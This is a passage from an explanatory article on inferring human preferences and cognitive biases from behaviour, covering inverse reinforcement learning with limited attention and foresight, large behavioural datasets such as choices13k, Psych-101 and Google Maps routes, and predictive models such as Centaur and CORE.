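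The human explanations are better evidence. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for the two paths, knowing that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first path and avoiding temptation highest for the second. Another 71 people, who explained the paths without that background, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. The model's three most plausible explanations in each case matched theirs. It gave temptation less weight because that explanation requires the rewards to fall in a narrow range.

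These experiments show that the model's inferences about other people roughly match those of its human judges. They don't show that either is right about what the walker wanted, since the walker was a drawing on a grid and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Limited attention

A driver who runs over a patch of ice may not have noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what drivers tend to overlook from how they drive. The model works in four steps:

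1. The driver picks a set of objects C to pay attention to, such as two of the cars and one patch of ice.
2. The driver plans the best route as if nothing else were on the road. Call the resulting policy π_C.
3. The set gets a score: the reward that this plan would really earn, minus 1 for each object in the set, plus a bias weight for each object of a given type. A negative weight on ice means a tendency to ignore ice.
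4. The driver picks the set by softmax choice over these scores.

An observer sees the driving but not the set, so the likelihood of a trajectory adds up all the possible sets:

P(trajectory) = Σ_C P(C) × Π_t π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

A driver with a weight of −10 on ice is more likely than not to notice a patch only if noticing it raises the expected reward by more than 11 points. In one simulated scene, this driver runs over a patch where slipping does little harm but avoids one next to parked cars, while a driver with a weight of −100 runs over both patches.

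Banerjee and colleagues first tested whether they could recover known weights. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, each with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trajectories per driver. Maximum likelihood recovered the weights for ice and cones well but those for parked cars poorly, because a bias can be inferred only where it is strong enough to change what people do. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the trip ends, so drivers nearly always watch for one that is in the way, whatever their weight for parked cars.

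They then asked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same behaviour as an unusual preference for ice. They took 100 trajectories from a driver with a weight of −10 on ice and fitted a bonus for driving on it, along with the discount rate and two kinds of noise. The fitted policy was much noisier than the driver and sometimes missed the goal. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted policy crossed the first and largely avoided the second. However, this test allowed only a simple bonus for ice. A separate reward for every action in every cell would match how often the driver took each action, but it would not explain the behaviour.

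The last experiment used ten real traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo. In each simulation, the driver attended to one other vehicle, chosen partly based on its motion. A neural network trained in advance supplied the driving policy, so the researchers did not have to plan again for every possible set of objects. The method reliably recovered the three bias weights of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trajectories per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, which was the minimum it needed to converge.

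A program with a known bias, not a human, drove the car under study in these trajectories, although the other vehicles followed recorded human routes. The method also assumes that the reward is known. If a real driver minded hitting cones less than that reward implies, the method could misclassify this as inattention to cones.

### Limited foresight

People also differ in how far ahead they plan, and the same person may plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from human data. It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu and colleagues), in which one network learns to distinguish human actions from a program's.

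Their version learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps h and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network, the router, then gives the probability of each planning depth in each state. The model's prediction is a weighted average:

P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) × π_h(a | s)

The researchers fit the router last, by maximum likelihood, with the reward and the policies held fixed.

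The data came from two computer tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a simulated road within 30 seconds, and the planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. In both tasks, people could choose from five actions at each moment. Kim and colleagues held out 8 of the 40 road layouts and 4 of the 22 highway scenarios for testing.

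The table shows how often each model's top guess matched the person's action, and the model's average log-loss, which is the negative log of the probability it gave to that action. Lower log-loss is better.

| | Crossing: correct | Crossing: log-loss | Highway: correct | Highway: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
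| Depth varies by episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth varies by state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Direct imitation | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

Letting the depth vary by state works better than letting it vary by episode. Both versions use the same policies, so the gain doesn't come just from having more of them. But the best model with a reward function has a log-loss only slightly better than 1.61, the score for giving each of the five actions a 20% chance. Its first guess is usually right, but it is far too confident when it is wrong. Direct imitation predicts single actions much better, though the model with state-dependent depth came slightly closer to people's success rates over whole episodes. It missed by 18 percentage points in the crossing task and 12 on the highway, while imitation missed by 19 and 14.

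In the crossing task, the fitted planner explained some of the waiting that the learned reward alone did not. Kim and colleagues divided the situations into ten groups by the person's position and the distance to the nearest car. The reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, but people waited more often than they stepped forward in six, and the fitted planner did so in four. Changing the planner had less effect on the reward itself, which correlated with the standard method's reward at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway.

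It is less clear whether the inferred depth measures foresight. If the learned estimate of later rewards were exact, every depth would lead to the same policy, so the depth partly reflects errors in that estimate. Kim and colleagues compared the depths with questionnaires. More anxious people varied their depth less in the crossing task (a correlation of −0.30), but after controlling for task score the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. People with higher motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, shifted to greater depths near other cars on the highway and, less clearly, to smaller ones in the crossing task. Kim and colleagues interpret both as larger versions of the shifts most people make. However, the highway shift barely reproduced when they retrained the model from a different random start. I would want to see the depth change in an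 experiment, such as one that puts people under time pressure, before treating it as a psychological measurement.

### Fixing the reward and measuring the bias

These models all fix some parameters in advance and infer the others from the data. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) generalises this approach. A planner maps a full set of parameters to behaviour. An inverse planner takes the observed behaviour and the fixed parameters, and returns the values of the remaining parameters that best reproduce the behaviour. The paper calls the fixed parameters normative and the inferred ones descriptive. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward and fixes everything else at its rational value. Someone auditing a hospital may instead want to fix the reward at what doctors ought to pursue and measure how they depart from it.

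The paper's example has three bias parameters. Flexibility has the same role as β in softmax choice. Optimism measures how strongly a person favours beliefs under which things turn out well. Adaptivity measures how readily a person incorporates surprising evidence.

Two of these biases can lead to the same behavior, as in a simulation of a doctor ordering tests. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. The doctor loses 1 point per test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis, and loses 36 for a wrong one. The chance of illness is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third test. An over-optimistic doctor stops after two because they overestimate how conclusive two positive results are. A doctor with low adaptivity interprets the results correctly but also stops after two because they are willing to decide on less evidence.

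Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that both doctors are rational, so it attributes their early diagnosis to less concern about mistakes. The true ratio of the penalty to the prize is −3.6, but the method estimated −2.7 for the optimistic doctor and −2.6 for the other, each with a margin of about 0.3. These estimates are too close to tell the doctors apart, and both understate how much the doctors care about avoiding mistakes. With the reward fixed at its true value, the three-parameter model did distinguish them, using 1,000 simulated trajectories. The distinction matters to anyone trying to help, because the optimistic doctor needs better information about the test, while the other needs to order another test.

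*Inverse Decision Modeling* also applies the scheme to the records of 1,737 patients in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors chose whether to order a brain scan. With a fixed penalty for each scan and a fixed reward for reaching 90% certainty, the estimated optimism parameter was 3.9 for all patients together, where higher numbers mean less optimism. It was about 600 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 920 for women and 2,270 for patients over 75. The paper points out that this caution matches medical knowledge about who is at risk. But the analysis uses the same reward for every patient, so if doctors think a firm diagnosis is worth more for an older patient, the model can only represent that as bias. The paper presents its parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and makes no claim about how doctors actually think.

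### When a bias and a preference fit equally well

Leaving both the reward and the bias free removes the need to guess either, but the data may then fail to pin them down. The pair of gambles shows how this happens. Suppose that distorting probabilities is an error, and that caring less about each extra dollar is a genuine preference. The parameter c then measures the bias and ρ the preference. Here are two people who fit the observed shares equally well, each with a suitable β:

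| | Strong distortion | Mild distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting parameter c | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Exponent ρ | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Takes $30, first problem | 78% | 78% |
| Takes $30, second problem | 42% | 42% |
| Cash value of a 50% chance of $100 | $28 | $28 |
| The same, with the distortion removed | $43 | $30 |
| Cash value of a 5% chance of $100 | $10 | $1 |

Adding a question about a coin flip for $100 would not help, because both people value it at $28. But a program that corrected for the distortion would pay up to $43 for that gamble on the first person's behalf and only $30 on the second's. Tversky and Kahneman found the same ambiguity in their 1992 data. Students who were more cautious about likely gains also took fewer risks on unlikely ones, and either the weights or the curvature of the value function could explain this pattern.

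A gamble with a small chance of winning does separate the two people, since the first would pay about $10 for a 5% chance of $100 and the second about $1. The median student in 1992 valued that gamble at $14, which is closer to the price that strong distortion predicts. A dataset that only repeated the original pair of problems could contain millions of choices and still not distinguish the two people.

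## What data are needed, and what do the largest datasets contain?

The data needed depend on what the researcher doesn't know. The table lists the main unknowns in the models described so far, with the records that help determine each one.

| Unknown | What the dataset should record |
|---|---|
| Reference point and effects of the menu | The options as the person saw them, including the ones they turned down |
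| False beliefs and inattention | What the person knew or could see at the time |
| Noise, and differences between people | Repeated choices by the same person, linked to each other |
| Sensitivity to wording | The same problem under several descriptions |
| Curvature of the value function and distortion of probabilities | A wide range of prizes and probabilities, varied separately |
| Impatience | The same pair of rewards at several delays |
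| Whether people want an action or its consequences | The same people in environments where actions have different results |

Repeated choices matter because one choice per person can't show how noisy people are. Suppose 60% of a group pick the safe option. The group may be noisy, with everyone picking the safe option 60% of the time, or divided, with 60% of people always picking it and the rest never picking it. Asking everyone again tells the two apart. In the noisy group, 52% of people give the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.4²), while in the divided group everyone does.

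Delays also need to vary. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be a hyperbolic discounter, or may halve the value of money for each day of waiting. Moving both payments 30 days into the future tells the two apart, because only the hyperbolic discounter switches to the $110. Changing the environment also helps distinguish explanations, as holidays did for the sleeper in the earlier example.

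Answers to different wordings of a question are harder to collect from one person, because people who notice the repetition may make their answers agree. Many experiments give each wording to a different group instead. The data then show how far the wording shifts the average choice, but not whose choices it changes.

### The main collections

Four of the five datasets below come from experiments, and the fifth comes from drivers using a navigation app.

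| Dataset | Content | People | Responses | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k | Choices between gambles | 14,711 | 242,879 | 17 |
| Psych-101 | 160 psychology experiments | 60,092 | 10,681,650 | 178 |
| Psych-201 | Psych-101 plus about 110 more tasks | 208,021 | 25,906,599 | 125 |
| SocSci210 | 210 US survey experiments | 400,491 | 2.9 million | 7 |
| Google Maps | Routes driven | Not reported | 110 million | Not reported |

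*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, a dataset of human choices between pairs of gambles. The researchers drew 13,006 pairs at random from a large space of possible problems and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person worked through 20 problems, choosing several times on each, and received $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one problem. In the total of 242,879 judgments, a person's repeated choices on a problem appear to count as one.

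Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, compared theories on 9,831 of the problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. With as few problems as earlier experiments had, the 1992 version of prospect theory, which weights each outcome according to its rank, predicted choices better than the simpler original, but with thousands of problems the original did better. A utility curve learned by a neural network predicted choices better than every formula theorists had proposed, but only once the network had about a quarter of the data.

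The main gap in choices13k is that the standard release gives only the share of people who chose each gamble, so researchers can't follow one person across problems. The stakes are also small, and all the problems use one layout. Randomly sampling problems rarely produces matched pairs that test for a particular bias, like the two problems with prizes of $30 and $45.

Psych-101 covers many more kinds of task and keeps each person's choices together. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled it from public data for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) and used it to train Centaur, a language model that predicts people's responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on each trial and what the person did. The researchers wrote the transcripts by hand and simplified some of the material, so the transcripts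 closely but not exactly match what participants saw. They left out experiments that would lose too much as text. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, most participants come from rich Western countries, and the transcripts omit personal details such as age.

Psych-201 fills some of these gaps. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*) invited researchers on social media to submit data, then lightly checked the submissions for formatting errors and bugs. The new collection has more studies of children and more cross-cultural studies, and its records include participants' ages, nationalities and questionnaire answers.

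Only some of the 25.9 million responses in Psych-201 tell us much about what people want. Of the roughly 110 tasks added since Psych-101, 17 fall under risky choice and three under choices over time. In others, people judge whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, or which of two patches is brighter. These questions have right answers, so the replies reflect knowledge and eyesight more than preferences. About a third of the added tasks involve learning from rewards, for example by choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Inferring a reward function from those tasks requires a model of what the person has learned so far. One study measures risk-taking with described lotteries, with a list of prices, and with outcomes that people sampled for themselves. Using several measures helps to separate a taste for risk from a reaction to one task.

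SocSci210 has the most people and the fewest responses from each. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built it for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), using experiments that a US programme ran on nationally representative samples. An AI agent converted each study's files into a common format that records the person's demographic details, the version of the experiment, the question and the answer. In one example, participants read a headline about how few young Americans have savings, then rate their worry about the economy from 1 to 7.

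Random assignment makes this dataset well suited to measuring how wording shifts average answers, but in many of the studies each person sees only one version. The answers are ratings or yes/no replies, and respondents usually give up nothing by choosing, say, 6 out of 7. Fitting a reward function to ratings also requires an assumption about how people turn their preferences into numbers. Kolluri and colleagues note that the data cover only the United States and contain no open-ended questions.

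### Routes from Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward function fitted to 110 million trips from two weeks of navigation and tested on another 10 million. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The data include each road segment's predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Worldwide, the best route under the fitted reward matched the driver's route exactly in 49.6% of test trips, compared with 42.8% for a hand-tuned formula.

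These trips cover more varied environments than experiments usually do. The same roads appear in trips to many destinations, so a preference for wide roads has to show up whatever the destination.

The data contain less information about what drivers saw and knew. The travel times come from historical traffic, so a driver who leaves the motorway to avoid a jam can look like someone who dislikes motorways. All the drivers had the app's navigation switched on, so their routes may partly reflect its recommendations. The researchers removed trips that contained loops, had a poor GPS signal or were unusually long. This removes many errors, but it may also discard detours that would reveal a bias, and it keeps any mistake that looks like a normal trip. The researchers acknowledge that the fitted reward will include some things that drivers don't really want.

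Errors in the records can distort the learned rewards. The most flexible version of the model learns a separate number for every road segment, 360 million in all. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a stretch of road as private because it has a gate. Drivers used the road anyway because they could see that the gate is never closed, so the model learned a large bonus for driving along it. The bonus improved the predictions by compensating for the map error, but it doesn't show that drivers have a special preference for that road.

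Google can't release the trips because of its privacy rules, so outside researchers can't test other choice models on them.

### How many people per question?

If n people each make one choice and a share p of them pick an option, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 60% of a sample chooses an option, the standard error of that share is 13 percentage points with 15 people and 2.4 points with 400. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 35% to 85% with 15 people and 55% to 65% with 400. The sample of 15 is therefore too small to show whether most people prefer the option.

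SocSci210 has about 480 answers for each version of each question, so a yes/no share of 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. In choices13k, about 16 people answered each problem, so the same share would have a standard error of 12 points if each person had chosen once. Each person chose five times, so the true error is somewhat smaller. It would be 5.5 points if each person's choices were independent, and 12 if people always repeated their first choice.

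The best network that Bourgin and colleagues trained on choices13k had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 9.5 percentage points on held-out problems. Much of this could be sampling error in the measured shares of people choosing each option, which no theory could predict.

The same 242,879 judgments could have covered about 600 problems with 400 people each. Using many problems with few people each suits a flexible model, because errors average out across similar problems, but it is less suitable for testing a single bias. In Tversky and Kahneman's groups of 77 and 81 students, the fall from 78% to 42% has a standard error of 7 points. With 16 people per problem, the standard error would be 16 points, making the same fall much less convincing.

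### What averages over people can hide

Adding more people reduces sampling error, but a dataset that keeps only their average choices still can't show how they differ. Suppose a change of wording makes half of them choose the safe option 30% of the time instead of 70%, and has the opposite effect on the other half. The overall share is 50% under both wordings, so a dataset of shares would show no framing effect even though everyone has a strong one.

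Averaging can also create a bias that nobody has. Take a population in which half the people are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and half are patient, with a factor of 0.95. Nobody discounts hyperbolically, and everyone follows softmax choice with β = 0.2. The table shows how many take the $100:

| | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient half | 100% | 50% |
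| Patient half | 29% | 45% |
| Everyone | 64% | 48% |

The majority choice switches from the earlier payment to the later one because both payments are worth almost nothing to the impatient half when they are a month away, so those people choose at random. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, and one answer per person to each question would not distinguish the two, because about half of the impatient people would pick the $110 by chance the second time. Asking each person both questions many times would distinguish them. The impatient people would split their answers about the later pair evenly, and the patient people would favour the $110 in both pairs, so nobody would go from favouring one payment to favouring the other.

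Real participants fall into distinct types. In the two-step task, one of the experiments in Psych-101, people make two choices in a row to find a reward. Some mostly repeat choices that were just rewarded, while others plan using what they know about where each first choice leads. Binz and colleagues measured how much each participant relied on planning and found a distribution with two peaks and some people in between. An average would fall between the peaks and describe few participants well.

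Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this, but 20 problems per person provide little data. Peterson and colleagues first fitted a model to everyone's choices, then adjusted its parameters for each person. On new choices by the same people, the adjusted model had a mean squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted the same way.

### Training on synthetic choices

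When human data are scarce, researchers can supplement them with existing theories. Bourgin and colleagues tried this on data from two public competitions to predict choices between gambles. The human datasets had at most a few hundred problems, too few to train a neural network from scratch.

Their source of synthetic data was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model that had done well at the task. BEAST compares gambles by their expected value and by imagined outcomes, then adds noise. It draws the imagined outcomes in ways that reproduce four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly about whether one wins or loses, and avoiding immediate regret. The method has three steps:

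1. Generate about 100,000 new problems and use BEAST to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce those predictions.
3. Continue training on the human data in very small steps, so that the network corrects BEAST without forgetting it.

On the 2015 competition's test problems, a network trained only on the human data had a mean squared error of 0.0739, or a typical error of 27 percentage points. The typical error was 10 points for BEAST, 8.4 for the best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning, and 7.3 for the pretrained network. The pretrained network's mean squared error was 24% lower than the previous best. In the 2018 competition, its mean squared error was 16% lower than the winner's.

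The benefit of pretraining shrank as the amount of human data grew. With 1% of the choices13k training set, pretraining cut the squared error from 0.039 to 0.016. With 4%, the pretrained network did better than a random forest (another common machine-learning method) trained on the whole set. With all the data, the two networks' errors were practically equal, at 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without.

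Pretraining makes biases harder to study because the network's predictions are still mostly BEAST's where human data are sparse, so an apparent bias there may come from the theory. The small competitions were also an unreliable basis for ranking theories. When Bourgin and colleagues drew random samples of 210 problems from choices13k, BEAST's error varied widely from sample to sample, and it stabilized only in samples of several thousand.

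### When participants guess

A large dataset can also differ systematically from a small one. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on choices13k could predict the 2015 competition data, and vice versa. The competition data came from 446 students in laboratories at two Israeli universities. A network pretrained on BEAST and then tuned to the laboratory data had an error of 7 points on new laboratory problems, but 17 on choices13k. Networks trained on the much larger online dataset did not predict the laboratory data well either.

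Laboratory and online participants differed most when one gamble was stochastically dominant. Such a gamble offers at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts, so choosing the other gamble is hard to defend as a matter of taste. In nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the dominant gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

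Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing more randomly. To test this, they took the laboratory network's prediction p for each problem and added two kinds of noise. Some people guess, and the rest choose like the students but with their log-odds pulled towards zero:

P(online) = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × σ(f × ln(p / (1 − p)))

Here g is the share of guessers, f is the factor that shrinks the log-odds, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The best fit, g = 0.28 and f = 0.62, reduced the squared error on choices13k from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and one trained on the online data.

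The formula shows what such noise would do to some familiar results:

| Share in the laboratory | Predicted share online |
|---|---|
| 95% | 76% |
| 78% | 64% |
| 42% | 46% |
| 2% | 20% |

The middle rows are the two shares from the original pair of gambles. The majority would still switch, but the fall would shrink from 36 points to 17, so the certainty effect would look about half as large. The last row could mislead a researcher more seriously. If only 2% of students would give up a sure $10 for a 1% chance of $100, 20% would appear to do so online. A model that doesn't allow for guessing might explain the extra gamblers by giving too much weight to small probabilities, and the researcher would then mistake inattention for a preference or a bias.

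A lower β can't fully correct for guessing, because softmax predicts that people almost never choose an option that is much worse. With 28% of people guessing, at least 14% choose the worse option however bad it is. A likelihood for online data therefore needs a separate term for guessing.

Thomas and colleagues inferred this explanation from the shares, since they couldn't see who was guessing. It leaves part of the gap unexplained, and the two groups also differed in nationality, pay and the number of times they faced each problem. Earlier research on attention is mixed. Laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions too, and in one comparison Mechanical Turk workers did better on an attention check. Records that link each person's answers would allow a more direct test, because someone who guesses between two gambles will contradict their earlier answer about half the time,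 while someone with a strong taste for long shots will usually repeat it.

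## How well do models fitted to these datasets reproduce human biases?

Models fitted to these datasets reproduce many human biases, but unevenly. When the choice is between two gambles, about 85% of the time the best models favour the option that most people chose. A small model of memory has reproduced three quarters of the published effects its makers tested it on, but it missed a framing effect and a decoy effect. Another model predicts people's next choice well but behaves unlike them when it has no human choices to follow.

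### Loosening a theory of risky choice

Peterson and colleagues used the gambles in choices13k to measure how much each assumption in a theory of choice reduces accuracy. They trained a series of neural networks, each of which could take any form consistent with its theory. One network learned a utility curve and otherwise followed expected utility theory. The next also learned how to weight probabilities, as in prospect theory. A third could combine a gamble's prizes and probabilities in any way, but had to value each gamble separately. The least constrained network, which they call context-dependent, took both gambles as input and could predict any split of choices between them.

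The table gives the share of problems on which a model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

| Model | What it can learn | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | A utility curve and a weighting curve | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent network | Any rule | 84.8% |

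Restricting a model to expected utility lowers its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, or 34 problems in a thousand. No model can reach 100% because the recorded choice shares contain sampling error.

Predictions of the exact shares improved most when the model no longer had to value each gamble separately. Under softmax choice, valuing gambles separately means that log-odds add up. If 73% of people prefer gamble A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both log-odds are 1, so the log-odds for A against C should be 2, which is a share of 88%. The context-dependent network can predict any share for A against C, even one below 50%. Averaging over people with different tastes can also break this rule, but Peterson and colleagues found similar results for individual participants in a second set of 1,000 problems.

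They then tested which parts of the context matter. Letting the value of a prize depend on the other prizes in the same gamble barely helped, but letting it depend on the prizes in both gambles helped a lot. Adding the probabilities helped only a little more.

An unconstrained network explains little, so the researchers identified the problems where older theories fell furthest behind it and built a simpler model to cover them. This model, a mixture of theories, has two utility curves, one of which weights losses more than gains, and two probability-weighting curves, one of which overweights small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips the curves and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble.

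The mixture performs within a point of the least constrained network and needs less data. It implies that people are loss averse on only some problems, depending mainly on the largest and smallest prizes and how spread out the prizes are. The fixed share may partly reflect guessing.

### Centaur

The mixture of theories handles only gambles, whereas Centaur handles any experiment that researchers can write out as text. Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, on the transcripts in Psych-101. The model processed whole transcripts, but its training score, the log score described earlier, counted only the participants' responses.

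The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing and also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. The table shows the average log-loss, where lower is better. The rows for gambles and delayed payments come from a preprint of the study, *Centaur* (Binz and colleagues, 2024).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, all experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
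| New participants, choices13k | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| New participants, earlier or later payments | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that gave every actual response a probability of 64% would have a log-loss of 0.44, and one that gave 57% would have a log-loss of 0.56. The specialised models are ones psychologists developed, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

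Part of Centaur's lead over the specialised models comes from how the researchers compared them. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur's input included everything the participant had done so far. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each person.

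Access to a person's earlier answers matters for choices13k. On a problem that splits people 60 to 40, a model that predicts the exact split still has a log-loss of 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip. A model that uses earlier answers to predict which kind of option the person tends to choose will do much better. The preprint reports that Centaur beat the estimated noise ceiling for choices13k, the best score that randomness in people's choices should allow. Its use of each person's history would explain how. Some of Centaur's lead over prospect theory may therefore reflect knowledge of the person rather than a better account of bias.

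### CORE

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) tried the opposite approach, with a small model built from principles that psychologists already accept. The model, CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), has 452,608 parameters and no prior training on ordinary text. Binz and Schulz fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, all of which recorded answers as button presses.

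CORE converts a transcript into speech sounds and processes them one at a time. Its memory is a table that links keys to values, and it starts each session empty. At each sound, the model does four things:

1. It fades what the memory holds, multiplying each feature by a number between 0 and 1.
2. It looks up what the faded memory predicts for the key of the current input.
3. It subtracts that prediction from the input and stores the difference under the key, scaled by a learning rate.
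4. It reads out the stored values whose keys resemble a query, which it also computes from the current input.

To illustrate the update with a single number, suppose the memory holds 0.2 for an option that now gives a reward of 1, the fading factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The memory fades to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the prediction error is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, and the new value is 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.59. In CORE, the fading factor and the learning rate depend on the current input, so the memory can fade quickly in one context and slowly in another. CORE stacks six layers of these memories, and a softmax turns the last layer's output into a probability for each button.

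On 597,873 held-out choices, CORE had a log-loss of 0.44 per choice (262,572 in total), compared with 0.65 (389,151 in total) for Centaur. CORE therefore typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, and Centaur 52%. (The log-loss of 0.44 reported for Centaur came from a different test set.) CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies.

This comparison favours CORE, which had trained on other sessions from all 62 studies, while Centaur had trained only on Psych-101. For a fairer comparison, Binz and Schulz trained a Transformer, the standard design for language models, on the same sessions as CORE and with matching dimensions. The Transformer's loss was 329,043, or 0.55 per choice, and CORE's was lower in every study.

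Binz and Schulz also removed CORE's components one at a time. Using one layer instead of six raised the held-out loss by 98,916, and removing forgetting raised it by 13,483. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors raised it by only 4,423, or less than 0.01 per choice, although prediction errors are central to most psychological theories of learning.

### Running without human choices to follow

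All these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their real history. A model can do well at this and still behave nothing like a person. For example, a person might choose the left button 50 times, notice that the right one has started to pay more, and then choose the right one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right. But if the model's own choices are fed back in as its history, it keeps pressing the left button forever.

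Researchers disagree somewhat about how well Centaur does on this harder test. Binz and colleagues ran it on three tasks and found human-like results. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to the participants' 52.8, and it showed a similar preference for the less familiar machine. In the two-step task, some of its simulated runs planned ahead, while others mostly repeated whatever had just been rewarded. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour.

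Namazova and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing Centaur on three tasks. The first was a simulation of a task like the one with two buttons, where the better option switches halfway through. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it made its own choices it adapted more weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The behaviour to match in this task came from a standard learning model, whereas the other two tasks used human data. On the horizon task, people change their behaviour with the number of turns left, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of current ones.

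The two groups measured behavior on the horizon task differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Binz and colleagues compared overall reward and an estimated preference for information, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often people and Centaur picked the better machine on each turn. A simulator can match an average but miss the pattern of choices behind it, which the task was designed to reveal.

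Binz and Schulz ran a broader version of this test on CORE. AI agents wrote a simulator for each experiment and a script to check for the effects reported in the original paper. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the published direction. Binz and Schulz dropped effects that the original human data did not show under the same analysis, and CORE reproduced 50 of the remaining 67.

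| Domain | Reproduced | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | – |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 | Doing better after seeing what the other option would have paid |
| Risk and delay | 9 of 13 | Preferring the option that wins more often when both are worth the same |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | Planning more after clearer instructions |
| Learning categories and functions | 9 of 14 | Learning rules better in blocks than mixed together |
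| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | A framing effect in moral dilemmas; a decoy-type effect in shopping |

In the shopping experiment, adding an inferior third option shifts people's preference from the cheaper product towards the better one. CORE's design allows for this effect, since it processes every option before choosing. Binz and Schulz suggest that language and social tasks rely on knowledge people pick up outside the laboratory, and any information CORE has about prices or moral dilemmas comes only from its training transcripts. Some other misses may be weak evidence about the model. Six were in the right direction but not significant, and some of those effects are fragile in people too, appearing in only 65% to 85% of resamples of the human participants.

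The 50 successes do not show that CORE could forecast a bias in a new experiment, because it had trained on data from these same experiments. The criterion for success also ignores the size of the bias. A simulated bias half as strong as the human one would still count if it were statistically significant, but the model's predictions of sales or savings would be badly wrong.

### General language models as stand-ins for people

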